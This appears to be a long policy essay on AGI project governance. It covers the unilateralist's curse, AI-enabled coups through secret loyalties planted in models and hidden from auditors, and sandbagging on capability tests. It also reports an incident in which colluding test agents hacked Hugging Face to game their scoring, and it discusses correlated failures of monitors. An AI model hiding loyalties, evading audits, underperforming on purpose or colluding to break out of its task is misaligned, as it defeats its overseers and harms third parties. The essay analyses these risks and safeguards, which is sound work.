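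Commenters on Hornbein's post objected that the model assumes everyone wants the same thing. Galileo and the Catholic Church disagreed about values as well as facts, and states in an AGI project often would too. American and Chinese leaders would probably disagree about the value of an American launch even if they had identical evidence about its safety, partly because each would care who launched. A vote between them would settle a conflict of interests, but their errors might not cancel out. The model still gives a reason to limit unilateral action when everyone has good intentions, and selfish motives can only increase the number of people willing to act.

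### Repeated gambles

The unilateralist's curse concerns several people judging the same fact. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* prompted a LessWrong debate about a different danger with the same formula. A commenter compared building an AGI to drawing from an urn that contains safe and dangerous systems. More projects mean more draws, and one dangerous system could be enough for a catastrophe. If each draw carries an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one in ten draws is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

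In the unilateralist's curse, p is the chance that somebody misjudges an act, whereas in the urn it is the chance that the act turns out badly. Voting and pooling evidence can prevent misjudgements, but a board that correctly estimated the risk of each act at 5% and approved ten of them would still face a 40% chance of catastrophe. To lower that chance, it would have to approve fewer acts or make each one safer.

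Merging the companies would reduce this danger only if the merged project took fewer risks in total. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that catastrophic risks can recur at many stages of AI development, including long after someone has built AGI. One project that trained and deployed ten new systems could therefore take as many risks as ten companies that each deployed one.

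The draws might not be independent, however. The 5% might represent doubt about whether the standard training method produces AI that secretly works against its developers. Ten projects using that method would then all succeed or all fail, and the total risk would stay at 5%. Whether any of them went ahead despite a flaw would depend on how well they judged the method, so the curse would apply after all. The commenter thought real draws were "somewhat independent", which would put the risk for ten of them between 5% and 40%.

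More projects also mean more chances of success. If each of five projects had an independent 40% chance of finding a reliable way to make AI do what its developers intend, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would find it. One of Forethought's authors replied that a single responsible laboratory could share such a solution, or produce evidence of danger that changed everyone else's behaviour. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors, and thought that destroying humanity was easier than protecting it. The author expected one good laboratory to matter more than one bad one for the next few years, but conceded that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons.

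## The director and the small group at the top

The unilateralist's curse concerns well-meaning people who misjudge an act. It doesn't cover a director who wants more power or no longer trusts anyone else with it. The main protection against such a director has always been that they need other people's help. An order to build a dangerous system takes effect only if engineers write the code, managers assign the chips and security staff don't intervene.

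Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how advanced AI could remove that protection. The paper is mainly about the seizure of a whole country, and it identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt it. The same methods would free a director from a board's control well before they allowed anyone to seize a country. The argument assumes AI systems that surpass top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, far beyond any that existed in April 2025. If such systems were as efficient as the human brain, a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

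### An AI workforce loyal to one person

An engineer who gets a disturbing order can refuse, stall, resign or tell a journalist. An AI system trained to obey the director above everyone else would do none of these things. Davidson and colleagues call this singular loyalty. Once such systems did the project's research, the director would no longer need the researchers' consent, and similar systems could later replace soldiers and civil servants. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive but could not keep him out, because the staff took his side. In a similar dispute at a project with an AI workforce, the outcome would depend on whose orders the systems followed.

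A project could end up with such a workforce without anyone planning to seize power. In one example from Davidson and colleagues, a leading project trains a system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers persuade the project that these would hurt productivity. The system will then carry out orders that are unethical but legal, possibly including an order to give its successor a hidden loyalty to the director. A better rule is hard to write because directors have real authority, and a system that second-guessed every order would be useless. It is also unclear what the system should do when two authorities disagree about what the law requires.

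Having only one project could make this better or worse. An engineer who objects to an obedient AI workforce can now leave for a competitor, which would be impossible under a monopoly. But competition also gives companies a reason to replace people quickly. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A project without rivals could keep people in the work for longer, if its director wanted to.

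### Secret loyalties

AI systems that were openly loyal to the director would be hard to sell, because no army would knowingly buy a robot that took orders from its manufacturer. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, and with one the director would not have to persuade the customer, the board or the auditors. If AI systems also hid the loyalty, the director would need no human accomplice.

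Davidson and colleagues describe how secret loyalty to the director could spread through AI systems. The director first replaces the researchers with obedient AI systems, then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation does the same to its successors, which eventually design the systems that governments and armies use. An inspector who examines only the finished military system may miss the loyalty, which originated several generations earlier, because the systems that built the military system may also have prepared it for the inspection.

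Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it. But in April 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover, and producing it took so much technical work that somebody would probably have noticed an attempt on a prominent model. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP), Davidson adds that a plotter might not know until late in AI's development whether a loyalty planted in a model would stay hidden. Somebody might keep a copy of the weights and run a newly invented test on it five years later. Training records and curious employees could also expose the plot, though he expects that superintelligent AI could eventually plan around them. He thinks the people best placed to plant a loyalty are those who give a model its final training. If they could read the testing team's code, they could train the model to pass the tests without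 that team's help. A project can make this harder by keeping the two teams' work separate.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that the risk of being deceived should be another deterrent, since a model that a director can make deceive everyone else may be deceiving the director too. Davidson was not convinced. A model that passes the tests it was trained to pass may still fail unfamiliar ones, and the director could keep some of those in reserve. Davidson conceded that a director who feared the model would hesitate to spread it through an army, but he thinks a coup could succeed if only 10% of the army's machines were secretly loyal to the director and the rest did nothing in a crisis.

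A single project would make secret loyalties much harder to catch. Two comparable laboratories could train their models by separate methods, and each could use its own to examine the other's. An army could also let one company's system operate a machine and give the other's the power to shut it down. With only one project, nobody outside it would know as much about hiding or finding loyalties as the people inside. The project's own AI systems would have to help with the audit, and they might share the loyalty they were looking for. Any secret loyalty in its models would also reach every institution that used them.

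Protection depends less on the number of organisations than on the number of independently trained models of similar ability. Ten companies would offer little protection if one were years ahead. Forethought's plan could provide some protection within a single international project, because it allows the project to hire more than one company. Two contractors could audit each other if they kept their code and staff apart, although a director with full access to both could defeat the arrangement.

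### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A director who wanted to outmanoeuvre a board or a government today would need good lawyers, strategists and hackers, any of whom might object. A director with sole use of AI systems better than all of them would not need their help, and opponents would have nothing comparable.

Sensible precautions could leave the most dangerous capabilities with a few people at the top. A project would keep its best hacking and weapons capabilities from the public, then from most of its own staff. The director might insist on unrestricted, unmonitored access, arguing that monitoring slows the work or creates legal risks. The director would also influence who got the chips. As AI systems took over research, fewer employees would need the newest model, until perhaps only the leaders had it. They could also hide how capable it was. A secretly loyal model could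 deliberately do badly on tests, and when Davidson and colleagues were writing, companies did not have to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally.

Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, but competition gives them a reason to sell good systems eventually. A monopoly could keep its best models to itself without losing customers. Supporters of a single project want it to be far ahead so that it can slow down without being overtaken, but that lead would also make sole access to its models very valuable. A lead of a few months could become enormous if AI were speeding up its own development.

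Davidson is less sure that access alone would be enough for a coup. He expects it would most obviously be used to get advice on placing loyal systems in important institutions. Davidson and colleagues show all three mechanisms working together in a fictional scenario set in 2030. The US government merges frontier development into "Project Prometheus" under Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his work into weapons, and an AI adviser that only he can use suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside the project has the expertise to notice. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves has military robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

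The scenario is not evidence that this would happen. In it, Reeves turns to secret loyalties because, like Rotblat, he fears what others will do with a dangerous technology. A selection process that screened out power-hungry candidates might well have appointed him.

Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% and called the number "very made up". He reached it by supposing that two of the necessary steps were each about 40% likely, which gives 16%, and then wondered whether he should go higher because there are two routes. The estimate covers presidents as well as company leaders and assumes no particular merger, so it doesn't measure how much a single project would add to the risk.

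### What could stop a director

A board can dismiss a director only if it learns of the problem in time and the project obeys its decision. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that once AGI existed, a company's chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or simply ignore it. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems refuse to help executives undermine the board's oversight. They also propose giving board members the same access to the models as executives, because otherwise the director could consult a far better adviser than the board could.

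To find a hidden loyalty in a model, auditors may need access to its internals, its training data, the training code and a record of every change to that code. They also need tools about as good as the project's own. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an internal audit that goes beyond ordinary government oversight and a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. The project would also plan its response to an internal power grab. All of these safeguards would be much weaker if the director could dismiss the auditors or decide who read their findings.

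Logs are useful because misuse can look innocent when each request is viewed alone. Finding a security flaw, for example, is the first step towards either repairing it or exploiting it. A reviewer who sees months of requests and knows the person's job has a better chance of telling which the person intends. But a log only helps if the director has no unlogged copy of the model and cannot switch the logging off. Reviewing it also comes too late to stop an act that takes an hour. For that reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring several people's permission before anyone uses a model without safeguards.

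Another suggested safeguard is to keep a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. This would expose tampering after training, but not a loyalty that the director planted during training, because the fingerprint would be computed from the already compromised model.

Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would set limits on the written specification that the AI learns to follow, including a ban on loyalty to any single country or person. The ban would stop a director from openly demanding obedience, but its protection against secret loyalties would depend on the audits. AI systems could not refuse all work on secret loyalties, because researchers have to build examples to learn how to detect them. Davidson and colleagues would log such work or require several people to approve it. Somebody must also interpret the specification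 when its meaning is unclear, and if the AI deferred completely to a committee of interpreters, the committee could stage a coup.

Perhaps the most direct remedy for exclusive access is to share the strongest models with employees, auditors, legislators from several parties and allied governments. But access to the same models means little if the director can run a million copies and everyone else can run ten. Sharing is also risky when the capability itself is dangerous. Davidson and colleagues would share strategic advice widely, give hacking tools first to people defending important systems, and restrict military capabilities while having several government bodies supervise them.

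They admit that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. They still expect the protections to help, partly because other powerful people would resist losing their access or their vote, and partly because they think many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. This is a good reason to put the protections in place early, while the director still needs people and before anyone knows who will benefit from removing them. A new international project could write them into its founding rules. Davidson thinks a carefully designed one could even be safer in this respect than today's companies, whose chief executives face few effective checks, though he would prefer several regulated projects.

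### Who controls a company now

Having several projects instead of one still leaves small groups at the top. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes one such group. The company will issue a special share to a firm owned by its seven co-founders. The share carries no right to profits but has 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. According to the filing, members of the public who buy ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

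No founder can cast those votes alone. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the public's votes. With all seven founders in place, a decision takes four of them, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would need three others. The number needed presumably falls as founders leave, to two when three remain. The share lapses if fewer than three remain for 90 days.

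A second group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat is vacant. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. He considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

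Eleven people thus hold most of the formal power over one of the world's leading AI developers. That power is more divided than in a company with one dominant founder, which makes it harder for a chief executive to take formal control alone. But voting on who sits on the board does not determine who can use an unreleased model on a given night, so the trust, like any other board, depends on being informed, having time to act and being obeyed.

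Founder control is not unique to Anthropic. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, a structure that usually leaves a small group with most of the votes. Having several laboratories therefore means having several such groups, which makes it more likely that at least one will abuse its position. The abuse is less likely to succeed, however, if the other groups have comparable AI and are paying attention.

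A merger might not remove these groups, because Forethought's plan relies on existing companies as contractors. If the project hired Anthropic and left the company's structure alone, the founders and the trust would still choose the people in charge of the work. The members could write tighter conditions into the contract, but they would then supervise a small controlling group rather than replace it.

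### Would a coalition restrain the director?

MacAskill argues in Forethought's plan that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single democracy to become authoritarian. Each member will fear that another could use the project to disempower it, so the members will probably demand checks and balances. He also thinks that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader in a coalition is much less likely to want to be one than a single leader picked at random. An interview summary, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, adds that several countries writing the AI's constitution together are less likely to make the AI loyal to one head of state.

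The version of the world government note on LessWrong, *thoughts on agi and world government*, puts rough numbers on the idea. Suppose that at any time a democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If n countries would have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, the chance that all their leaders are so inclined is

P = 0.2ⁿ

For four particular countries, this is 0.16%. If any four of the plan's nine founders would be enough, the chance that at least four have such leaders is 8.6%. If six were needed, the chance would fall to 0.3%. A coalition can therefore be much safer than one government, but how much safer depends on its voting rule.

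The voting rule in MacAskill's plan weakens his argument. With nine equal votes, the median leader would have authoritarian impulses only if at least five of the nine did, which is 2% likely on these assumptions. But the United States would hold 52% of the votes and settle ordinary decisions alone, so the chance that the deciding leader had such impulses would still be 20%. The two-thirds rules cover the plan's list of major decisions, which includes the choice of company but not the appointment of the project's director. Unless the members added that appointment to the list, the United States could appoint or keep a director against everyone else's wishes.

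The model also treats the leaders as independent. A war or a panic about a rival's AI could make all of them more willing to accept emergency powers at once. Even a 2% chance of such a crisis would matter more than the 0.3% chance of six leaders turning authoritarian separately.

A larger gap is that the calculation covers only political leaders. Reeves did not need any of them to be authoritarian, as long as they did not notice what he was doing. A coalition would be more likely to notice, since auditors from nine countries would be harder to bribe, intimidate or mislead than auditors who all answered to one government. But the coalition would also have to act, and enforcing the project's agreements is another of the plan's major decisions, so it needs two-thirds of the votes. If the director had Washington's support, the other members could not win that vote even if they all agreed, and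 they would have to fall back on their kill switches or their shares of the encryption key.

Fewer outsiders would be able to restrain a coalition, too. *AGI and World Government* points out that a government can monitor a company that is becoming too powerful and take it over by force. Other countries might restrain a single leading country by threatening war or cutting off its supply of chipmaking equipment. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain, and most of the countries that might otherwise object, would be much less vulnerable to either. A director who took control of the coalition's project would therefore have less to fear from outside than one who took control of a company.

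## Factions and AI agents inside the project

A director who faces little outside competition may still have rivals within the project. Forethought's *Should there be just one western AGI project?* notes that teams could keep racing each other after a merger. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* goes further, claiming that putting ultimate power in one organisation encourages an intense contest for control of it, which ruthless people often win. The essay gives no examples, but the reasoning is sensible, since control of the world's only AGI project is worth more than control of one laboratory among ten.

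Competition for chips would probably cause the most everyday friction. If promotion depended on producing the best model, a team that had to wait for chips would fall behind, so every team would have a reason to call its own model safe and a rival's risky. Contractors would bring loyalties from before the project. If the project hired two companies, their engineers would arrive with their own code, methods and managers, and perhaps shares whose value depended on which company's model the project chose. Staff on loan from a member state might expect to return to their government's service, and might take its advice or orders in the meantime.

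None of this lets a faction act alone until it controls something that a dangerous act requires, such as chips. In a project with ten million H100s, a team with 1% of them would have 100,000. If each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the team could repeat GPT-4's training run in about six days. It could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that MAGIC would impose on everyone outside the consortium, in seven hours. The team couldn't train the next frontier model, because that would take most of the project's chips. But it might retrain an existing model to remove its safeguards, which takes far less computation than making the model did.

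A team that writes and grades an evaluation can't deploy a model itself, but it effectively decides which models are deployed if the board approves whatever passes. It could also hold back a rival's model by failing it. Data centre staff can start or shut down copies of any model they can decrypt. A faction that had the weights, the chips and the building would need nobody else to run a model, so a project has good reason to put different people in control of each.

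### How Los Alamos got a rival

The US nuclear weapons programme shows how a faction can acquire its own people and buildings. After the Second World War, a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ran the programme. At first one laboratory, Los Alamos in New Mexico, designed the bombs, but by the end of 1952 there were two.

The quarrel began during the war. According to OSTI's *Edward Teller*, a biography from the US Department of Energy, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, chose Hans Bethe over the physicist Edward Teller to head the theoretical division. Teller kept neglecting his assigned tasks to work on the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that uses an atomic bomb to ignite a much larger explosion. Bethe found this "irksome". In June 1944 Oppenheimer dealt with this early faction by giving Teller a small independent group that reported directly to him.

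The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October the General Advisory Committee (1949) of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, a panel of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, even though it gave such an effort better than even odds of success within five years. Six members wanted an unconditional commitment not to develop the bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. In a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners wrote that the problem could not "be finally resolved within the Commission". President Truman decided in favour of the bomb on 31 January 1950.

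Truman's decision left open who would do the work and how fast. Teller disagreed with the senior staff at Los Alamos about both, even after he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a promising design in early 1951. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director, apparently suspected Teller of trying to create a competitor. In December 1951 Teller asked Oppenheimer's committee for a second laboratory, which it refused.

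Teller found more support in the Air Force. *The Second Weapons Lab* (Ramos 2020) describes a programme under competing pressures from the armed services. The Air Force wanted huge bombs for its long-range aircraft, while the Army and Navy wanted small ones for the battlefield. When Oppenheimer contributed to a study that favoured small weapons, the Air Force cut off his access to its secrets and tried to start its own laboratory near Chicago. The Air Force's chief scientist, David Griggs, helped Teller get a meeting with the Secretary of Defense in March 1952. Teller then briefed a subcommittee of the National Security Council, and the AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, gave in. Ramos acknowledges that his version differs from most others and that he knows of no records for some of Griggs's contacts. But the Energy Department's biography agrees that Teller and his allies forced the second laboratory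 on a reluctant AEC.

Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, adds a more practical reason why the AEC gave way. Another physicist, Ernest Lawrence, already had a site and a staff. In 1950 he had obtained a disused naval air station at Livermore, California, for a giant particle accelerator meant to make material for bombs. The accelerator failed, but his young physicists had also used the site to prepare a successful experiment for a 1951 nuclear test. Oppenheimer and Dean later testified that the existing site and staff had helped to change their minds. The AEC had paid for this base for a different purpose, before anyone had approved a rival to its existing laboratory.

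Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 staff and a budget of $600,000, mainly to assist Los Alamos. Ramos writes that Teller thought this was a charade and threatened to quit unless the laboratory could design its own weapons, and that Dean gave in again. Its first designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, produced embarrassingly small explosions. Yet within about two years the laboratory had more than a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million. By the end of the 1960s, most warheads in the US strategic stockpile were Livermore designs, according to the laboratory's own account, *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (Science & Technology Review, 1998).

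The AEC did try to limit the rivalry through an unwritten rule that Livermore would not compete for staff or copy Los Alamos designs. The MIT thesis *Warhead politics* describes how the two laboratories adopted different strategies despite having almost identical missions, while Congress encouraged them to compete. The first full test of the hydrogen bomb took place only two months after Livermore opened, so Washington Monthly's claim that this competition produced the bomb sooner is doubtful. At most, the threat of a rival may have hurried Los Alamos along.

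Livermore could not use or even test a bomb on its own, since it depended on the AEC for money and permission. But it weakened Los Alamos's power to halt a design, even though the programme was still one organisation on paper. Los Alamos had been able to stall a design by assigning few people to it, but now Livermore might take it up. If each laboratory judged independently and was as fallible as the agents in the unilateralist's curse, adding a second one would raise the chance that somebody pursued a harmful design from 16% to 29%.

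### When dissenters cannot leave

Teller quit Los Alamos for the University of Chicago in 1946 because the laboratory would not fully support his research. He couldn't build a hydrogen bomb at a university, so he had to come back and fight for it inside the programme.

AI researchers who disagreed with their company's leaders have been able to leave and start a rival. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, using private money and rented computing power. Their departure removed a dispute from OpenAI but created another company that can train and deploy frontier models by itself. Under a global monopoly, researchers could still resign but could not start or join a rival.

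That would stop disagreements from creating new developers, which is an advantage of a single project. It would also give managers less reason to listen to dissenters. Those who stayed would have more reason to hold on to any chips or tests they controlled and to look for powerful friends. Teller's threat to quit worked partly because he had admirers in the Pentagon whom Dean did not want to antagonise. In an international project, every national group would have a possible sponsor in its own government from the start, and some of those governments could offer a data centre.

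Such disputes may not improve safety. In 1952 the faction with the strongest sponsor wanted to build more weapons, and to build them faster. A cautious faction might also find a sponsor, but a military or finance ministry will usually have more use for a new capability than for a delay.

### AI agents as a faction

A faction inside an AGI project might consist of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July 2026, a large group of agents organised itself inside OpenAI during the incident in which models being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give a detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety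 organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand unedited transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

OpenAI began the test on 8 July with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. It had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. Many of those agents looked for another way to get a passing score and found one another in the process. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored.

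The group divided up the work. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even if it had run for a very long time. More than 90% of the 533 agents active during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they also treated helping the group as useful and showed a general inclination to help "peers".

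Most of these agents would fail the independence test for a unilateral decision point because they relied on one another, but the group as a whole passed. It had the means, it needed no human's cooperation, and it got into another company's systems before anyone stopped it. The attack faded on 12 July largely because many agents' runs had ended and it had produced little that helped them with the scoring. This was far from a bid to control a project, since the group was trying to improve its score and had no lasting organisation, but anyone looking for factions in a list of OpenAI's departments would have missed it.

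Agents would also strengthen human factions, for the same reason they would free a director from needing staff. A team leader with enough chips could start thousands of agents in an afternoon, whether or not anyone had built a secret loyalty into them.

### Why copies fail together

The agents in July shared a goal and a mistaken belief that the automated grader would check how they had reached their answers. Much of their joint effort went into dealing with this nonexistent check.

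Copies of one model have the same weights, so a blind spot left by training is present in all of them. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured this by having models infer teammates' hidden characteristics from their behaviour. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. If errors were independent, three observers would all have misread the same teammate 3.4% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 0.15% with Claude Opus 5.5. The actual rates were 16% and 9%. A project that used three copies of the better model to watch for trouble would therefore get much less protection than the model's accuracy suggests.

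As with human colleagues, shared errors also make a lone mistake less likely. Suppose a project runs 1,000 agents, each with a one in 1,000 chance of attempting some dangerous act. If the agents err independently, the chance that at least one tries it is 63%, but any attempt usually involves only one or two agents, and the others may notice. If the error is entirely shared, the chance of any attempt falls to 0.1%, but if one agent tries it, all 1,000 do, including any copies assigned to monitor the others.

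Agents can also influence one another. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put groups of agents, typically 50 running the same model, through repeated choices between two opinions. At each step one agent saw what all the others currently supported and then chose for itself. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed

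P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, β is how strongly agents follow the majority, h is the model's own leaning, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the opinion it leans towards 60% of the time. If 95% of the group supports the other opinion, that share drops to 4%, so the majority can persist even though every member leans against it.

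De Marzo and colleagues found that such majorities could last for about 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. In one experiment, they added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them, and the group kept the opinion it had adopted. The opinions concerned subjects such as energy policy, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so the experiments show a mechanism that could operate in a project but not how often it would lead to a dangerous act. The July agents may have joined the attack because others had, but their similar training or shared goal could also explain why so many took part.

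Keeping several companies would only partly reduce the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models from the same developer. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that models from different developers share errors too, so counting companies may overstate how different their models are. Each company also runs many copies of its own models, and the July incident happened at one of several competitors. A merger would probably mean more copies of fewer models. A project that let two contractors keep training separate models would lose less variety than one that moved everyone to the highest-scoring model.

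## Member states that hold model copies, key shares or data centres

Member states would be the best-equipped factions in an international project, because they have their own courts, police and armies. A state's ability to act alone depends on what the project gives it to hold, which could be a full copy of the model, a share of the key that decrypts it, or a data centre on its soil. MacAskill's plan, Intelsat for AGI, gives its nine founding states key shares and data centres but no copy that any of them could decrypt alone.

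### A full copy for each state

A state with its own copy doesn't have to worry about losing access. If European governments had held the weights of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the American order to withdraw the model would not have affected them. But no other member could stop a state from misusing its copy or from publishing it, which would give everyone the model. If each of nine states independently had a 5% chance of misusing or losing its copy, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

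*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways to make a model copy that its holder can use but can't easily take apart. A developer can encrypt the weights so that only approved hardware can decrypt them. It can tie the model to tiny physical irregularities unique to one chip, so that the model runs correctly only on that chip. Or it can build the weights permanently into a chip's circuits, as the company Taalas does. Each Taalas chip runs one model at about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second per user, roughly ten times the speed of ordinary AI chips. A state that received such chips could not change the weights, but it could use the model for anything the model's training allowed, and nobody abroad could take it back.

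*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for sharing a model between states. The recipient would run an encrypted copy on its own locked chips. It could use the model in private, but it could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards, and the sender could not withdraw the copy later. If the locks hold, a state that mainly fears losing access would get most of the benefits of a full copy without being able to publish the weights.

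### How to split a key

In the footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing to split the key to the encrypted weights. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this method in 1979. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three states should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 10, and 13 becomes 2.

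1. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3. This gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, which has the key as its value at x = 0.
2. The dealer gives each state one point on the line. State 1 gets f(1) = 10, state 2 gets f(2) = 13, which wraps round to 2, and state 3 gets f(3) = 16, which wraps round to 5.
3. States 1 and 2 pool their points. Between x = 1 and x = 2 the line goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from x = 1 gives 10 − 3 = 7, the key.

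State 1 alone knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. Every key from 0 to 10 is consistent with that. A key of 4, for example, would mean a slope of 6. The share therefore gives state 1 no information about the key, and a faster computer wouldn't help.

To require six states instead of two, the dealer uses a curve that six points determine:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵ (mod p)

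Here s is the key, the five a's are random, and p is a very large prime. Each of the nine states gets one point on the curve. Any six can together work out the curve and read off s, while five learn nothing about it. Only the key needs splitting, so each share is a few dozen bytes, even if the encrypted model is two terabytes.

The dealer sees the whole key and could keep it, and would then be able to act alone. The holders can avoid this by generating the key together. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), three sites built a joint encryption key in a chain, with each site adding its own contribution and keeping its own secret share. They then fitted a survival model to lymphoma data. No site could read the others' contributions, and the results matched an unencrypted calculation to within 2 × 10⁻¹². Each site supplied a partial decryption, so nobody ever assembled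 the full key. But all three sites had to take part, so any of them could have blocked the result by refusing or by losing its share.

### Six founders out of nine

Any six of the nine founders can decrypt the weights, and there are 84 possible groups of exactly six. Five founders (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and need only one more. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are in the plan because they provide essential parts of the chip supply chain. They can prevent the Five Eyes from decrypting the weights only if all four refuse to take part.

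The United States' share counts the same as New Zealand's. Twenty-eight of the 84 groups don't include the United States, so six allies could decrypt the model over American objections and run it in the half of the project's data centres that lie outside the country. That may be a reason to doubt that Washington would accept the rule. Aarne and Petrie expect any major state to insist on its own veto in such a system, because the others could otherwise combine against it. With an American veto, decryption would need the United States and five others, so the United States could block it alone.

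How safe is a threshold of six? Say that a founder defects if it gives its share to a group that wants to decrypt the weights without authorisation. If each founder has a 5% chance of defecting, and they decide independently, then

P(at least 6 defect) = Σ (from j = 6 to 9) C(9, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95⁹⁻ʲ ≈ 0.0000012

or about once in a million. This is an enormous improvement on the 37% chance that at least one of nine full copies goes astray.

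But the founders would not decide independently. The Five Eyes share intelligence, so a report that China was about to overtake the project would reach all of them, perhaps with the same mistakes in it. If they moved as a bloc, with a 5% chance of defecting together, and each of the other four still had its own 5% chance, the probability of six defections would be

0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁴) ≈ 0.9%

which is about 8,000 times higher. A crisis could have a similar effect without any alliance. If there were a 1% chance of a war or panic in which every founder was as likely as not to defect, that alone would contribute about 0.25%. The United States could also put pressure on allies that depend on it for defence. The once-in-a-million figure is really a measure of how well the scheme works against unrelated betrayals, and those are probably the least likely kind.

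Founders can also lose their shares. If four did, the remaining five could never decrypt the model. Backups would prevent this, but each backup could also be stolen.

### Who can outvote whom

MacAskill's proposal distributes votes by equity. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, which have agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Other members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies may also buy equity, but only countries can vote.

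The American majority settles ordinary decisions. For major ones, the main proposal requires two-thirds of both the votes and the founders, but the draft treaty attached to it requires only two-thirds of the votes. The treaty also omits the key shares and the kill switches. These omissions may well be an oversight, since MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong, but they have a large effect on the voting arithmetic. He doesn't specify whether equity that carries no vote still counts towards the total.

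| Equity counted in the vote | Total | US share of votes | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52% | No |
| All except the 23 points open to other members | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' equity | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

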